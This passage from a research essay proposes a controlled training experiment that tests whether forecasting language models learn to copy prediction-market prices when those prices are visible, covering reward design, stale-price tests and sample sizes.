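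The benchmark charges agents for evidence, and the agents that could see the odds stopped buying it. The result therefore doesn't show what they would have done with free evidence.

These comparisons changed only what models could see after training. Afifi and colleagues come closest to testing a change in what a model sees during training, with a variant in which the price was visible. Its calibration error fell from 0.099 to 0.065, but that doesn't show whether the model simply copied the price or deferred to it for good reason. Learning to repeat a well-calibrated price would also improve a model's calibration.

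### The missing experiment

No published training run appears to have changed only the baseline term in the reward, or only the visibility of the price, and then measured the effect on accuracy. A good template is the comparison of five scoring rules by Turtel and colleagues in 2026, which changed only the reward. The missing experiment could use four versions of the training, alike in everything else:

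| Version | Price in the prompt | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | Never | Log score |
| B | Always | Log score |
| C | On a random half of questions | Log score |
| D | Always | Log score minus the market's log score |

Comparing A with B isolates the effect of seeing the price. B and D differ only in the baseline term, which cancels in group-relative training. If the two runs use the same random seeds and D also subtracts the market's score from the penalty for failed answers, they should produce the same model apart from rounding. Any larger difference would point to a bug.

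The trainer could repeat versions B and D with one answer per question to test whether the baseline term makes learning faster or more stable. A fifth version could divide the difference by b(1 − b), which would change how much each question counts.

The prices shown to the model should range from current to about ten days old, with their dates shown. If every price is current, the model may have almost nothing to add. When a price is old, recent news gives the model a reason to depart from it. The search archive should include that news but exclude pages that quote the market.

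The trainer would then test every model on new questions with no price, a current price and an old price. The old prices would show whether a model copies the price it sees, and the questions without a price would show whether version B had come to depend on the market. Version C would test whether hiding the price on half the questions prevents that dependence. Counting searches and giving the retrieved articles to independent readers, as Ye and colleagues did, would show whether seeing the price leads a model to look for different evidence or just less of it.

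Detecting a five-point improvement takes about 1,460 independent test questions, so the 965 that Turtel and colleagues used would be too few. Asking for five answers to each question wouldn't help much, because all five share one outcome. Each version also needs several training runs, since two runs with the same reward can produce different models.

The experiment need not take much computing. Levy trained models of up to 7 billion parameters in two to three hours on a single H100 chip. At three hours a run, training each of the four versions three times would take about 36 hours, though longer prompts and live searches would add to that. A model that small may be unable to find anything traders have missed, but training one could still show whether models that see the price during training learn to copy it.
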